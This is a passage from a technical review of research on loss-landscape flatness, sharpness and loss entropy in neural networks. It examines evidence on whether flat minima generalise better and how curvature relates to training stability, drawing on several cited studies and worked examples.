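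### Local entropy in a shallow network

Pittorino and colleagues' study is the only one in this group to compute an entropy over perturbations for individual networks and compare it with their test errors. They used a very small network, with 784 inputs and nine hidden units, that learned to tell dresses from coats in 500 black-and-white images. In such a network, belief propagation, a message-passing method from statistical physics, gives the local entropy of a solution without sampling. For each of several training methods, they found solutions from 50 random starts. The methods that produced higher local entropy also produced lower test errors. Ranking the methods by local energy, which is computed from the training error, gave the same order.

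Some of these methods were designed to raise local entropy, but they could have improved generalisation in another way. To check this, Pittorino and colleagues also trained the network by an ordinary method with different amounts of dropout. More dropout again gave higher local entropy and lower test error, though dropout could be the common cause of both.

Belief propagation does not extend to general deep networks, so there they measured only local energy. They took 14 networks of one design from the public collection of a competition in predicting generalisation (*NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, 2020). The networks differed in dropout, batch size and weight decay. They added noise to each weight with a standard deviation of half the weight's size, and the resulting rise in training error had a Pearson correlation of 0.90 with the test error. The correlation is strong, but it comes from 14 networks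 in one pool, with three settings varying together.

Deep networks trained for high local entropy also had lower local energy, and most of them had lower test errors. On a small version of ImageNet, Entropy-SGD reduced the error of a ResNet-50 from 45.2% to 41.7%. A much stronger network on CIFAR-10 gained nothing from a related method that uses several replicas (2.2% against 2.1%). The final training losses were not identical, and stopping every run at the same training loss would have made the comparison cleaner.

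Pittorino and colleagues give two conditions for the correlation between flatness and test error. The networks must have the same architecture, since otherwise their landscapes may not be comparable, and nearly the same training error. They observed no correlation for networks with different training errors.

### Larger models and other optimisers

Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested weight-scaled sharpness on more modern networks, mostly transformers. They trained some from scratch on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned the image model CLIP and the language model BERT. Sharpness did not predict generalisation well. It mainly followed training settings such as the step size, and a larger step size improved generalisation in some set-ups and worsened it in others. In several cases the sharper networks made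 fewer errors on data unlike the training data. This is the most serious evidence against a general link between sharpness and generalisation, because the measures already accounted for rescaling of the weights.

Balsubramani's results show that the sign of the correlation can depend on what varies. He trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and 8,192 images. The larger batch gave a sharper network and a wider generalisation gap, as in the experiments of Keskar and colleagues. When he varied the optimiser instead, the relation reversed. The Lion optimiser produced the flattest network, which also had the closest fit to the training data and the widest gap. The close fit may again explain the low curvature. In another set of 12 trained networks, the relative entropy from his PAC-Bayes bound had a rank correlation of −0.50 with the gap across optimisers.

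### A 2026 benchmark with corrupted images

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, extended the design of Jiang and colleagues to images that differ from the training data. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted and perturbed versions of the test images. They measured the generalisation gap as training accuracy minus accuracy on the altered images.

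They first computed rank correlations with one setting varying at a time. Sharpness measures correlated most consistently with the clean-image results, and many correlated positively with the results on both kinds of test image. They then counted how often each measure ranked a pair of networks wrongly. A broad range of measures worked fairly well for pairs that differed in weight decay, but many did no better than chance for pairs that differed in step size. Step size was one of the settings on which sharpness did best in 2019, with networks of a similar design. Nakai and colleagues trained for 100 passes instead of to a fixed loss, which may explain part of the difference, though the test images also changed.

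The most practical test used each measure to pick one network from a group. The regret is the chosen network's generalisation gap minus the smallest gap in the group, divided by the difference between the largest and smallest gaps. It is 0 when the chosen network has the smallest gap.

| Basis for choosing | Average regret | Choice among the best 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-scaled sharpness, initial weights as reference | 0.132 | 58% |
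| Size of the gradient with respect to the input | 0.135 | 65% |
| Sharpness | 0.144 | 62% |
| Accuracy on clean held-out images | 0.178 | 58% |
| Training loss | 0.195 | 50% |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 20% |

Sharpness was useful here, but its advantage over held-out accuracy is small. The averages cover only 26 groups, and the 95% intervals for all five measures overlap (0.084 to 0.188 for the best measure, 0.111 to 0.255 for held-out accuracy). Nakai and colleagues also kept only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, a limit they did not set in advance. A network can have a small generalisation gap but low accuracy if it does badly on the training images too. Anyone who wants the best network still has good reason to use held-out data.

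### Evidence from volume

Other researchers have studied how much of the whole weight space generalises. They fix p before training, so the problem with p's centre does not arise.

Suppose we draw weights at random from p and keep only the networks that classify all n training examples correctly. These networks make up a fraction V of p. A network with a true error of at least t classifies n independent examples correctly with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−tn). Averaged over training sets, the networks we keep with a true error of at least t therefore make up at most e^(−tn) of p. When t is a little above log(1/V)/n, this is much smaller than V, so almost every network we keep has a true error below t. Since log(1/V) is also the relative entropy between the networks we keep and p, this is a PAC-Bayes argument in which a network either fits all the training examples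 or is rejected.

*Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (Maurer, 2025) proves a version for the Gibbs distribution that applies to a single network drawn from it, not just to an average. The ceiling on that network's gap falls as the total volume of networks with a similar or lower training loss grows. For digit recognition with 10,000 examples at T = 0.00001, Maurer calculates that a ceiling of 0.01 requires networks with a training error below 0.001 to make up only about e^(−100) of p, or 4 × 10^(−44). That fraction is too small to check by drawing networks at random.

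The volume in Maurer's theorem covers every basin, so wide basins elsewhere can tighten the bound for a network in a narrow one, although the Gibbs distribution rarely draws such a network. Loss entropy measures only the region around one solution. That region is part of the total, so its volume gives a valid but looser upper bound, provided we measure it with a p that does not depend on the training data. Scherlis and Belrose's volume estimates meet this condition because they use the Gaussian from which the initial weights were drawn.

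At high temperature, the theorem's guarantee does not depend on volume. If T is much larger than 1/n, the Gibbs distribution generalises on any data, including random labels, because it barely fits the training set. With the same 10,000 examples, guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 requires a temperature of about 0.01, at which the training error may be very large.

#### Generalisation without a clever optimiser

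Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that a network can generalise when its weights are drawn uniformly, within a bounded range, from all the settings that fit the training data. This procedure favours flat or simple solutions only to the extent that they occupy more volume in weight space.

The proof assumes that a small network, with w units per layer and d layers, could explain the data. A large network with W units per layer and D layers can contain a copy of it. The useful units must not depend on the others, which constrains roughly w × W weights in each layer, and the rest can take almost any value. Such copies therefore occupy far more volume than bad networks that fit by luck. The error is of order wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors, instead of growing with all W²D weights. Earlier proofs of this kind assumed weights with a finite set of values. With continuous weights,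 each constrained weight must also be able to vary slightly, so the proof needs the small network, rather than the large one, to be flat enough to tolerate small errors in its weights.

The bound still requires more training data than is typical in practice. With 1,000 units per layer, 10 layers and a small network of width 10, the large network has about nine million weights, and w × W × D is 100,000 before multiplying by the other factors. A training set of 50,000 examples is too small for the bound to rule anything out. Madhow and Wang also allow some training labels to be wrong. If a fixed fraction of them are, the bound on the error is proportional to that fraction times W, which is weak for wide networks. Nobody could run this learner on a real problem, so the theorem concerns typical networks and can't rank two particular ones.

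#### The high-entropy advantage

Experiments are consistent with this. Ge Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used a Monte Carlo method to estimate the volume of weight space at each level of training and test error, for small networks that separate points on a spiral. Among networks with no training errors, those that made up most of the volume had very high test accuracy, which rose with network depth.

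*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* found that high-entropy solutions generalised better than those from ordinary training on arithmetic, tabular data, images and language, in networks with up to a million weights. The advantage was smaller in wider networks, so it may not extend to today's large models. Ordinary training may already reach typical solutions when a network is wide, which would explain the smaller advantage, but the result does not establish that.

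A follow-up, *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), compared networks that all solved an arithmetic task and then had to memorise new, noisy examples. The high-entropy networks kept about 95% of their accuracy on the original task, while those trained with the AdamW optimiser kept about 75%.

### Which studies measured an entropy over perturbations

Most of the evidence concerns relatives of loss entropy.

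| Study | What it measured | Entropy over perturbations of a trained network? |
|---|---|---|
| Pittorino and colleagues, shallow network | Share of nearby weights with no more training errors | Yes, in pass-or-fail form |
| Pittorino and colleagues, deep networks | Average rise in training error under noise | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Largest perturbation that keeps training error within 10% | No |
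| Neyshabur and colleagues | Worst-case and average loss increase, with weight norm | No |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Weight-scaled sharpness | No |
| Balsubramani | Largest curvature and log-determinant | No |
| Nakai and colleagues | Sharpness and many other measures | No |
| *High-entropy Advantage* | Volume of weight space at each loss and accuracy | No, an entropy over the whole space |
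| Madhow and Wang | Volume of all networks that fit the data | No, a theorem about the whole space |

Baldassi and colleagues also computed an entropy of this kind, but for a single-unit classifier with a convex loss. No study in the table computed loss entropy with a smooth loss for a deep network, so the claim that it predicts generalisation for such networks relies on results from related measures.

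How much of their evidence applies to loss entropy depends on the temperature. At high temperature, −T log Z approaches local energy, so the favourable results for random perturbations should apply, along with the failures for dropout. At low temperature, the most similar measure is the log-determinant, which did poorly in Balsubramani's comparison and in the Rényi sharpness experiments. There is hardly any evidence at intermediate temperatures.

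The missing experiment is feasible. It could evaluate 1,000 perturbed copies of each of the 2,187 networks in the design of Jiang and colleagues on 5,000 training images. This would take about 219,000 passes through the training set, which is about as much data as training every network for 100 passes, and would need no gradients. The same loss increases could be reused at every temperature T high enough for random copies to work, and would show whether the ranking improves as T falls or whether local energy already contains all the useful information.

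## Cases where sharpness and generalisation come apart

The claim that flat minima generalise better can mean three things, and a counterexample to one may not refute the others. The first is that, among trained networks, flatter ones tend to have smaller generalisation gaps. The second is that making a network flatter, while changing nothing else, would shrink its gap. The third and weakest is that training methods that seek flatness, such as SAM, produce better networks, possibly for reasons unrelated to flatness. If a large step size flattened networks and also improved them in some other way, flatness would correlate with better generalisation without causing it.

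### Flat networks that memorise

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, tested the causal claim by asking whether all of the flattest networks generalise. A network counts as flattest if no other network that fits the training data exactly has a lower Hessian trace. The inputs were strings of 30 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label was the product of the first two. They trained four networks with one hidden layer of rectified units, each on 100 of the roughly one billion possible strings, using SAM one example at a time.

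| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Biases in the hidden layer | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its input. Batch normalisation divides each unit's output by its typical size across examples, while layer normalisation divides all the outputs for one example by their joint length.

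The first two rows support the causal claim. For networks without biases, Wen and colleagues proved that a minimal trace keeps the weights small, so the error on unseen strings scales roughly as the string length divided by the number of examples. With batch normalisation, SAM found an interpretable solution, in which the first-layer weights for the two relevant inputs had norms of about 42.5 and those for any other input had norms of at most 5.65.

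When units have biases, a network can have the lowest Hessian trace of any network that fits the data and still fail to generalise, because a unit with a bias can respond to a single training string. Wen and colleagues constructed a network with one such unit for each of the 100 training examples. It fits every label, but an unseen string activates none of its units, so it outputs zero and is wrong on every string it has not seen. When the fit is exact and the loss is the squared error, the trace is twice the average squared gradient of the output. That squared gradient is at least 2√31 for every string of this length, so the trace is at least 4√31, or about 22.3. The memorising network reaches this minimum, and so does a network with four units, one for each combination of the first two numbers, which is right on every string.

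SAM reached a much lower trace than ordinary gradient descent with weight decay, but its network generalised far worse, and its performance declined after about 4,000 passes through the data. With layer normalisation, a memorising network also has the same trace as one that generalises, but SAM found a network that generalised almost perfectly. Low trace can't be the whole explanation for that result.

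#### What loss entropy says about the tie

The two solutions have equal traces but different eigenvalues. In the memorising network, each example depends on its own weights, so the curvature is divided evenly among 100 directions. In the four-unit network, examples that share a unit also share weights, which concentrates the curvature in a few directions.

In the quadratic formula, −log Z rises more slowly as each eigenvalue grows, so for a fixed trace it is largest when the eigenvalues are equal. There can be no more curved directions than examples here, so at every temperature the memorising network is the sharpest of the networks that tie for the lowest trace. The table assumes 25 training strings for each combination of the first two numbers, and the values for the four-unit network with biases are estimates for random strings.

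| Network | Solution | Trace | Largest eigenvalue | −log Z at σ²/T = 1 | −log Z at σ²/T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biases | Memorising | 22.3 | 0.22 | 10.1 | 157 |
| Biases | Four units | 22.3 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 106 |
| Layer normalisation | Memorising | 2 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 54.9 |
| Layer normalisation | Four units | 2 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 7.9 |

The calculation compares only two constructed solutions, one that generalises and one that memorises. Loss entropy favours the one that generalises, the largest eigenvalue favours the one that memorises, and the trace can't separate them. The formula is accurate only while perturbations are too small to switch units on or off, and the difference in loss entropy fades at high temperature. Nobody has proved that every network with the highest loss entropy generalises, and the spectrum of the network that SAM actually found is unknown.

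*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) defends flatness by calling the counterexamples known at the time pathological and pointing to the correlation between flatness and generalisation that large benchmarks found in practice. This defence is weaker here, because SAM reached a bad solution by ordinary training.

*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) derives conditions under which flatness and generalisation are connected. The training data must represent the distribution well, and the network must be robust to small changes in its features. A hundred strings out of a billion are a small sample, and flipping one of the first two numbers always reverses the label. On this view, flatness helps only on suitable data, which is a weaker claim than the one Wen and colleagues refuted.

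### Large weights flatten the loss

In *Flatness is a False Friend*, Diego Granziol argues that the cross-entropy loss makes curvature a misleading guide to generalisation. Suppose a network chooses between two classes, and let m be the margin, the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the other. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its second derivative with respect to m is 0.105 at m = 2 but only 0.000045 at m = 10. Larger weights generally produce larger margins. Their effect on the curvature through the layers is polynomial, while the second derivative of the loss falls exponentially as the margin grows, so the landscape flattens.

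Weight decay keeps the weights small and usually improves performance on unseen data. If the argument is right, networks trained with weight decay should be sharper and also generalise better. Granziol trained networks with and without it and found both effects. The Frobenius norm in the table is the square root of tr(H²).

| Network and data | Gain in accuracy from weight decay (points) | Measure of curvature | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
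|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 0.6 | Largest eigenvalue | 12.3 | 15.8 |
| One hidden layer, MNIST | 2.3 | Frobenius norm | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 164-layer ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.2 | Frobenius norm | 0.00005 | 0.003 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Over 5 | Frobenius norm | 0.00000023 | 0.0001 |

On CIFAR-100, the adaptive optimiser Gadam generalised better than stochastic gradient descent (SGD), though the largest eigenvalue at its solution was almost 40 times higher. Both runs had a training accuracy above 99.6%. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) also reports that networks that generalise better can have sharper solutions.

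These results weaken the claim that sharpness correlates with generalisation, and using loss entropy at a fixed σ and T doesn't solve the problem. At high temperature KL(q‖p) is proportional to tr(H²), so for the wide ResNet it would be about 190,000 times larger with weight decay than without, and the network that generalises better would look much sharper.

Scaling the noise to the weights doesn't help either. For a single weight w with margin equal to w, scaled noise multiplies the curvature by w², giving 0.42 at w = 2 and 0.0045 at w = 10, so the larger weight still looks flatter. Setting T in proportion to the training loss changes the result. With unscaled noise, the ratio of curvature to loss is then 0.83 at w = 2 and 1.00 at w = 10, close to a tie. With scaled noise, the ratios are 3.3 and 100, so the larger weight looks far sharper. The ranking of the same two networks therefore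 depends on the conventions for setting the noise and T, which is a weakness in a measure of flatness.

One reply is that the comparison is unfair, because networks with weight decay fit the training data less closely. Jiang and colleagues stopped every run in their benchmark at the same training loss for this reason, and flatness predicted generalisation much better there. Granziol's results would then show that we can't use flatness to compare networks at different training losses, which is still a serious restriction.

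#### A cut-off set by weight decay

In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) argue that flatness is the right idea but that the trace and the largest eigenvalue are the wrong ways to measure it. They instead use the soft rank, with its cut-off c set to the weight decay coefficient.

The theory behind this is a classical result that the generalisation gap approaches tr(CH⁻¹)/n for large samples, where C is the covariance of the gradients from individual examples, H is the Hessian of the loss including the weight decay penalty, and n is the number of training examples. If the network is calibrated (its probabilities match the true frequencies) and its errors and confidence are unrelated to the derivatives of its outputs, C equals the Hessian without the penalty, and the gap is approximately the soft rank divided by n. For example, a soft rank of 667 with 50,000 examples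 gives a predicted gap of about 0.013 in the loss.

Measuring curvature relative to the weight decay coefficient can reverse which of two networks counts as sharper. Suppose network A is trained with a coefficient of 0.0005 and has 1,000 directions of curvature 0.001, while network B is trained with a coefficient of 0.000001 and has 1,000 directions of curvature 0.0001. A has ten times the curvature of B in these directions, but its soft rank is 667 and B's is 990. The quadratic formula for loss entropy gives the same ranking as soft rank if T/σ² equals each network's coefficient, since −log Z is 549 for A and 2,308 for B.

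Shoham and colleagues trained small fully connected and convolutional networks on three image datasets, varying the training set size, weight decay, batch size and step size. They replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix and computed Kendall's correlation with the generalisation gap.

| Measure | Correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 |
| ½ log det(I + F/c) | 0.82 |
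| Trace | 0.28 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 |

The second measure is the quadratic formula for −log Z at T/σ² = c, with F in place of H. It is the closest thing to a direct test of loss entropy at an intermediate temperature, and the result is very favourable, but the correlation pools all the networks instead of varying one setting at a time. The first two measures also contain the weight decay coefficient, so some of their advantage may come from including a training setting that affects the generalisation gap.

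The theory also holds less well in the regime that Granziol studied. If the network isn't calibrated, the predicted gap has an extra factor, roughly the ratio of the network's squared error to its uncertainty. When a network fits its training data almost perfectly, this ratio is close to zero on that data, but it can be very large on unseen data where the network makes confident mistakes. Shoham and colleagues showed that the factor can't be estimated from the training data in this case, and the soft rank predicted the gap less well as overfitting increased. Loss entropy should therefore be least reliable for overconfident networks, even with the best cut-off.

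### Better networks that look sharper

More training data almost always improves a network. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) studied how it affects flatness. They trained networks on different fractions of a dataset and compared them all on the loss landscape of the smallest fraction.

Like Scherlis and Belrose, they estimated volumes from distances along random directions. They used 500 directions, scaled to the size of the weights, and measured how far each went before the training loss reached 0.1. The longest distance mostly determines the estimate. When the loss was measured on 60 MNIST digits, a network trained on those digits occupied a larger volume than one trained on all 60,000, but its test accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 97.7% for the other network.

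The loss landscape changes as the dataset grows. For image data, the distance at which each network's own training loss crossed the threshold followed a power law in the number of examples. The last column of the table shows the effect of 1,000 times more data, calculated from the fitted exponents.

| Data and network | Test accuracy, 0.1% of the data (%) | Test accuracy, all the data (%) | Remaining distance (%) |
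|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 67.5 | 97.7 | 28 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 70.5 | 99.1 | 55 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 63.9 | 88.2 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 19.7 | 52.8 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 23.0 | 75.5 | 20 |

In a network with 100,000 weights, reducing the distance to 28% of its original value shrinks the volume by about 55,000 orders of magnitude. Fan and colleagues conclude that good solutions exist in the small-data landscape but occupy so little of its volume that training never reaches them. Adding data shrinks the volumes of poor solutions faster than those of good ones, until a good solution has the largest volume.

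Loss entropy would almost certainly give the same ranking, because the volume below a loss threshold is a version of local entropy that counts each point as either below the threshold or not. The result didn't depend on any one threshold. It also didn't depend on using the longest distance, since the network trained on 60 digits usually looked flatter by the mean and shortest distances too.

This comparison is arguably an unfair test of a flatness measure. The better network carries information from 59,940 digits outside the 60 used to compute the small landscape, and no property of the loss on those 60 could reveal it. The PAC-Bayes bound is consistent with this, since with 60 examples and δ = 0.05 it allows the test error to exceed the training error by 0.22 even when the relative entropy is zero.

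When the training set stayed the same, flatter minima mostly generalised better in Fan and colleagues' results. Smaller batches and SAM both gave larger volumes and better accuracy, and adding mislabelled examples during training, even about 3% as many as the original examples, gave noticeably smaller volumes. So the result refutes a universal correlation between flatness and generalisation, but not one restricted to networks trained on the same data.

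The modular arithmetic experiment is harder to answer because the data did not change. Small networks trained on about a third of the possible sums first memorised them and learned the general rule much later, a delay known as grokking. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly moved and the test accuracy rose substantially, but the volume shrank steadily, so the networks were sharper after they had learned the rule.

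Fan and colleagues suggest that this network is simple even though it is not flat. Other researchers have found that networks become more compressible as they grok. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber valued flat minima because they need fewer bits to describe, but this network seems to have a short description without being flat. A defender of their argument can still hold that networks with short descriptions generalise, but only by giving up flatness as a reliable measure of description length.

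### Does training seek flat solutions?

A common explanation of why networks generalise is that SGD settles in flat regions, and solutions in flat regions generalise. The evidence so far concerns the second claim, but two related theories challenge the first.

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, start from the difference between a gradient step and the smooth path of steepest descent. A step of size η goes in a straight line, while the path bends as the gradient changes. To leading order, SGD therefore behaves like smooth descent on a modified loss,

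L(w) + (η/4)⟨‖g‖²⟩

where g is the gradient of a single batch and the average is over batches. Ziyin and colleagues call the extra term an effective entropy and its pull on the weights an entropic force. The name is confusing here, because the term measures the size of batch gradients and not the spread of a distribution over perturbations.

At a minimum of L the full gradient is zero, but the gradients of individual batches are not if the labels contain noise that the network can't fit. The extra term then pushes the weights along the valley floor to where the batch gradients vary least. Full-batch gradient descent doesn't push the weights this way at a minimum.

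#### A worked example

Take a linear network with two inputs, two outputs and two layers, which must learn to copy its inputs. The inputs are independent with variance 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The labels are noisy, and the noise in the second output is r times as large as in the first. One family of minima gives the path from input i to output i a first-layer weight aᵢ and a second-layer weight 1/aᵢ. Every member of the family computes the same function. The trace is

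tr(H) = 2(a₁² + 1/a₁² + a₂² + 1/a₂²)

which has its lowest value, 8, when all the weights are 1. With batches of one example, the average squared gradient is

(1 + r²)(a₁² + a₂²) + 2(1/a₁² + r²/a₂²)

When r = 1, this quantity is also lowest with all the weights at 1, so SGD is biased towards the flattest solution. When r = 10, it is lowest at a₁ = 0.375 and a₂ = 1.19. The quiet output's path then has a second-layer weight of 2.67, which makes the loss sharply curved. SGD is still biased towards this solution because that output has little noise, so the extra curvature adds little to the gradient fluctuations.

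| Noise ratio r | Trace, flattest solution | Trace, SGD's solution | −log Z, flattest solution | −log Z, SGD's solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 8 | 18.7 | 2.20 | 3.06 |
| 100 | 8 | 146 | 2.20 | 5.12 |

The last two columns use the quadratic formula with σ²/T = 1. The difference is smaller when measured by loss entropy, but it still shows that SGD moved to a sharper place. In every row, four of the eight directions in weight space are exactly flat because the two layers can compensate for each other. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026), which studies such redundancy, calls this false flatness because it gives no information about the function.

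Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, solved the same problem for linear networks of any depth. In the limit of small step sizes, every solution that SGD is biased towards has the same trace, whatever the starting weights. These solutions are the flattest possible if the noise is equal across outputs, and can be arbitrarily sharp if it is unequal. For a ten-layer version of the example, their formula gives a trace 2.9 times the minimum at r = 10 and 25 times at r = 100, compared with 2.3 and 18 times for two layers. The noise imbalance therefore affects the trace much more than depth does.

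Xu and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks, including transformers, and found that more unequal label noise again led to sharper solutions. In a linear network, the sharpening stopped when they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent. They suggest that unequal noise may also lead to sharper solutions in language models, because words like "the" are often easier to predict than nouns.

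The defenders have three good answers. First, in most networks the noise of SGD is strongest along the sharpest directions, which helps the weights escape from sharp minima. Huang and Deng therefore regard flat regions as the typical outcome, except when label noise is unequal. Second, weight decay also pushes the weights toward flatter solutions. In the worked example the trace is exactly twice the sum of the squared weights, so the solution with the smallest weights is also the flattest. Third, the theory covers small step sizes, and Xu and colleagues accept that large ones might suppress the sharpening. For a step size η, the stability limit also caps the largest eigenvalue at 2/η, which is 20 when η = 0.1.

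The two theories mainly undermine the explanation that networks generalise because SGD tends to find flat minima. Neither directly contradicts the correlation between flatness and generalisation. Every solution in the example makes the same predictions, so the test error is the same despite an 18-fold difference in trace. This is a problem for the claim that flatness causes generalisation, at least when flatness means curvature in the raw weights. The rescaled networks of Dinh and colleagues pose the same problem.

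### Why flatness-seeking training might help anyway

The claim about training methods has the best practical support. SAM improved accuracy on many tasks soon after its introduction, which is useful whatever the reason. The layer-normalisation experiment by Wen and colleagues is the clearest evidence that the reason can be something other than flatness. The memorising and generalising solutions both had the lowest possible trace, and SAM still found the one that generalises. Wen and colleagues did not identify the mechanism. The largest eigenvalue doesn't explain this result, since in the calculation above it is 25 times smaller for the memorising solution.

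Methods that seek flat minima are not guaranteed to improve generalisation. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025), a study of convex problems, proves that a sharpness-aware version of gradient descent reaches flat minima, but that in some problems these generalise strictly worse than the solutions of ordinary gradient descent. SAM itself may stop at a minimum that is not flat, and may also generalise worse. Using loss entropy to measure sharpness wouldn't avoid the first result if the loss is constant over the whole range of the perturbations, because every measure of flatness then gives its best score.

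The size of the benefit also varies widely. In Fan and colleagues' fully connected networks, SAM reached 67.8% accuracy on MNIST with 60 training digits, against 67.5% for the AdamW optimiser. Training on all 60,000 digits raised accuracy by about 30 points for both, to 97.8% with SAM and 97.7% with AdamW.

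## Using loss entropy to predict stability

Flatness is more directly linked to stability than to generalisation, because flatness and stability both concern what happens when a network's weights change. The training algorithm can change them, damage can change them after training, and a tiny difference between two runs can lead to different weights. Loss entropy is much better suited to some of these cases than to others.

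### Divergence in training

In a quadratic bowl, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum along principal direction i by 1 − ηλᵢ, where η is the step size and λᵢ is the Hessian eigenvalue for that direction. Training therefore converges only if ηλᵢ < 2 in every direction, so the largest eigenvalue limits the step size.

Loss entropy combines the curvatures in all directions, while the stability of gradient descent at a given step size depends on the largest Hessian eigenvalue. For example, networks A and B, with curvatures (1, 1) and (3, 0), have the same loss entropy at σ = T = 1. But at a step size of 0.8, each step of gradient descent cuts A's loss to 4% of its previous value and nearly doubles B's. With σ = 1 and T below 1, loss entropy ranks B as the flatter network because B's flat direction offsets its steep one, although the flat direction does nothing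 to stabilize gradient descent along the steep one.

Loss entropy can still give a step size that is guaranteed to be safe. If the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, its largest eigenvalue is at most (T/σ²)(1/Z² − 1). This bound is 3 for both A and B, so any step size below 0.667 is safe for both. The actual limit is 0.667 for B and 2 for A. But the bound is useless for large networks. In the earlier example with a million directions and σ²λ/T = 0.01, it exceeds the largest eigenvalue by more than 4,000 orders of magnitude. Raising the temperature lowers the bound toward the trace of the Hessian, which is still a million times the largest eigenvalue.

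#### The edge of stability

Real networks often keep learning at the edge of stability, where the largest eigenvalue hovers around 2/η, even though training on a quadratic loss would diverge there. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Cong et al., 2025) explains that the curvature of a neural network's loss varies with the weights. When the largest eigenvalue reaches about 2/η, the loss starts to oscillate, and the oscillations push the weights towards regions of lower curvature.

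The two-weight loss L = ½w₂w₁² shows how. Its curvature along w₁ is w₂. The slope along w₂ is ½w₁², so gradient descent reduces the curvature faster when w₁ is further from zero. With η = 0.5, the curvature limit is 4. If we start at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 4.2, w₁ changes sign at every step and its size grows from 0.1 to 0.32. After 17 steps the curvature is below 4, and the oscillations begin to shrink.

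According to the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*, a 2026 paper by Lawrence Wang and Stephen Roberts found that the directions of greatest curvature rotate during unstable periods, and that this rotation also steers training towards flatter regions.

Loss entropy is even less informative about divergence at the edge of stability. When the largest eigenvalue is 2/η, where η is the step size, its direction contributes −½ log(1 + 2σ²/(ηT)) to the quadratic formula. Two networks at the edge with the same step size can therefore differ in loss entropy only through their other directions.

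#### Critical sharpness

The largest eigenvalue is hard to compute for a large language model, partly because fast implementations of attention often lack second derivatives. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) defines critical sharpness, which can be computed without derivatives of the loss once the direction of the next update is known. It is 2 divided by the smallest step size in that direction that raises the loss. The search for this step size starts from a guess and doubles or halves it until it has found one step size that lowers the loss and one that raises it, then repeatedly halves the interval between them. This usually takes five or six forward passes.

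For gradient descent on a quadratic loss, critical sharpness is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the squared gradient along each direction. It is higher for B (3) than for A (1) because B's gradient has no component along the flat direction.

Critical sharpness predicts only whether the next step will lower the loss. In the bowl with curvatures 3 and 1, starting 0.1 away from the minimum along both axes, critical sharpness is 2.8 and the critical step size is 0.714. A step of 0.7 lowers the loss from 0.020 to 0.0186, but the next step of the same size raises it to 0.022, and the run diverges. After the first step, the gradient points almost entirely along the steep direction, so critical sharpness is close to 3 and the critical step size has fallen below 0.7.

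Kalra and colleagues first compared the measures on small image classifiers. With the full dataset in every batch, the largest eigenvalue rose steadily, while critical sharpness stayed almost constant and then jumped to the stability limit. With small batches, both rose gradually. In GPT-style language models trained with the Adam optimiser, critical sharpness followed the largest eigenvalue through the whole schedule of step sizes. (Adam rescales the gradient for each weight, so the relevant eigenvalue is that of a rescaled Hessian. Its limit is about 19 times higher than 2/η at the usual momentum setting of 0.9.)

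They then measured the critical sharpness of published checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with seven billion weights. It fell quickly at the start of training, then rose throughout the rest of the four trillion tokens of pre-training and the shorter stage that followed. This increase does not mean that the model was getting closer to divergence, because stability depends on critical sharpness relative to the step size. The step size was shrinking for most of this time, which raised the stability limit.

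A variant measures how far an update computed on one dataset can go before the loss on another rises. Kalra and colleagues used it to decide how much of the original training data to mix into further training on mathematics. With almost no original data in the mix, the loss on that data was about ten times sharper than the losses on other tasks. The sharpness curves for the tasks crossed when the share of original data was about 0.7. They trained the model on a billion tokens of each of several mixtures, and a share of about 0.6 gave the best balance between improving at mathematics and retaining general knowledge.

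Kalra and colleagues studied successful runs, so their results do not show whether critical sharpness would have predicted a failure. They did not test an entropy measure.

#### Training with perturbed weights

Ghosh and colleagues' own contribution concerns training that adds random noise to the weights before computing each gradient. The method draws M perturbations of standard deviation σ at each step and averages the gradients at the perturbed weights. On a quadratic loss, averaging leaves a random error in the step. If the weights are a distance a from the minimum along a direction with curvature λ, the expected squared distance after the step is

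(1 − ηλ)²a² + η²λ²σ²/M

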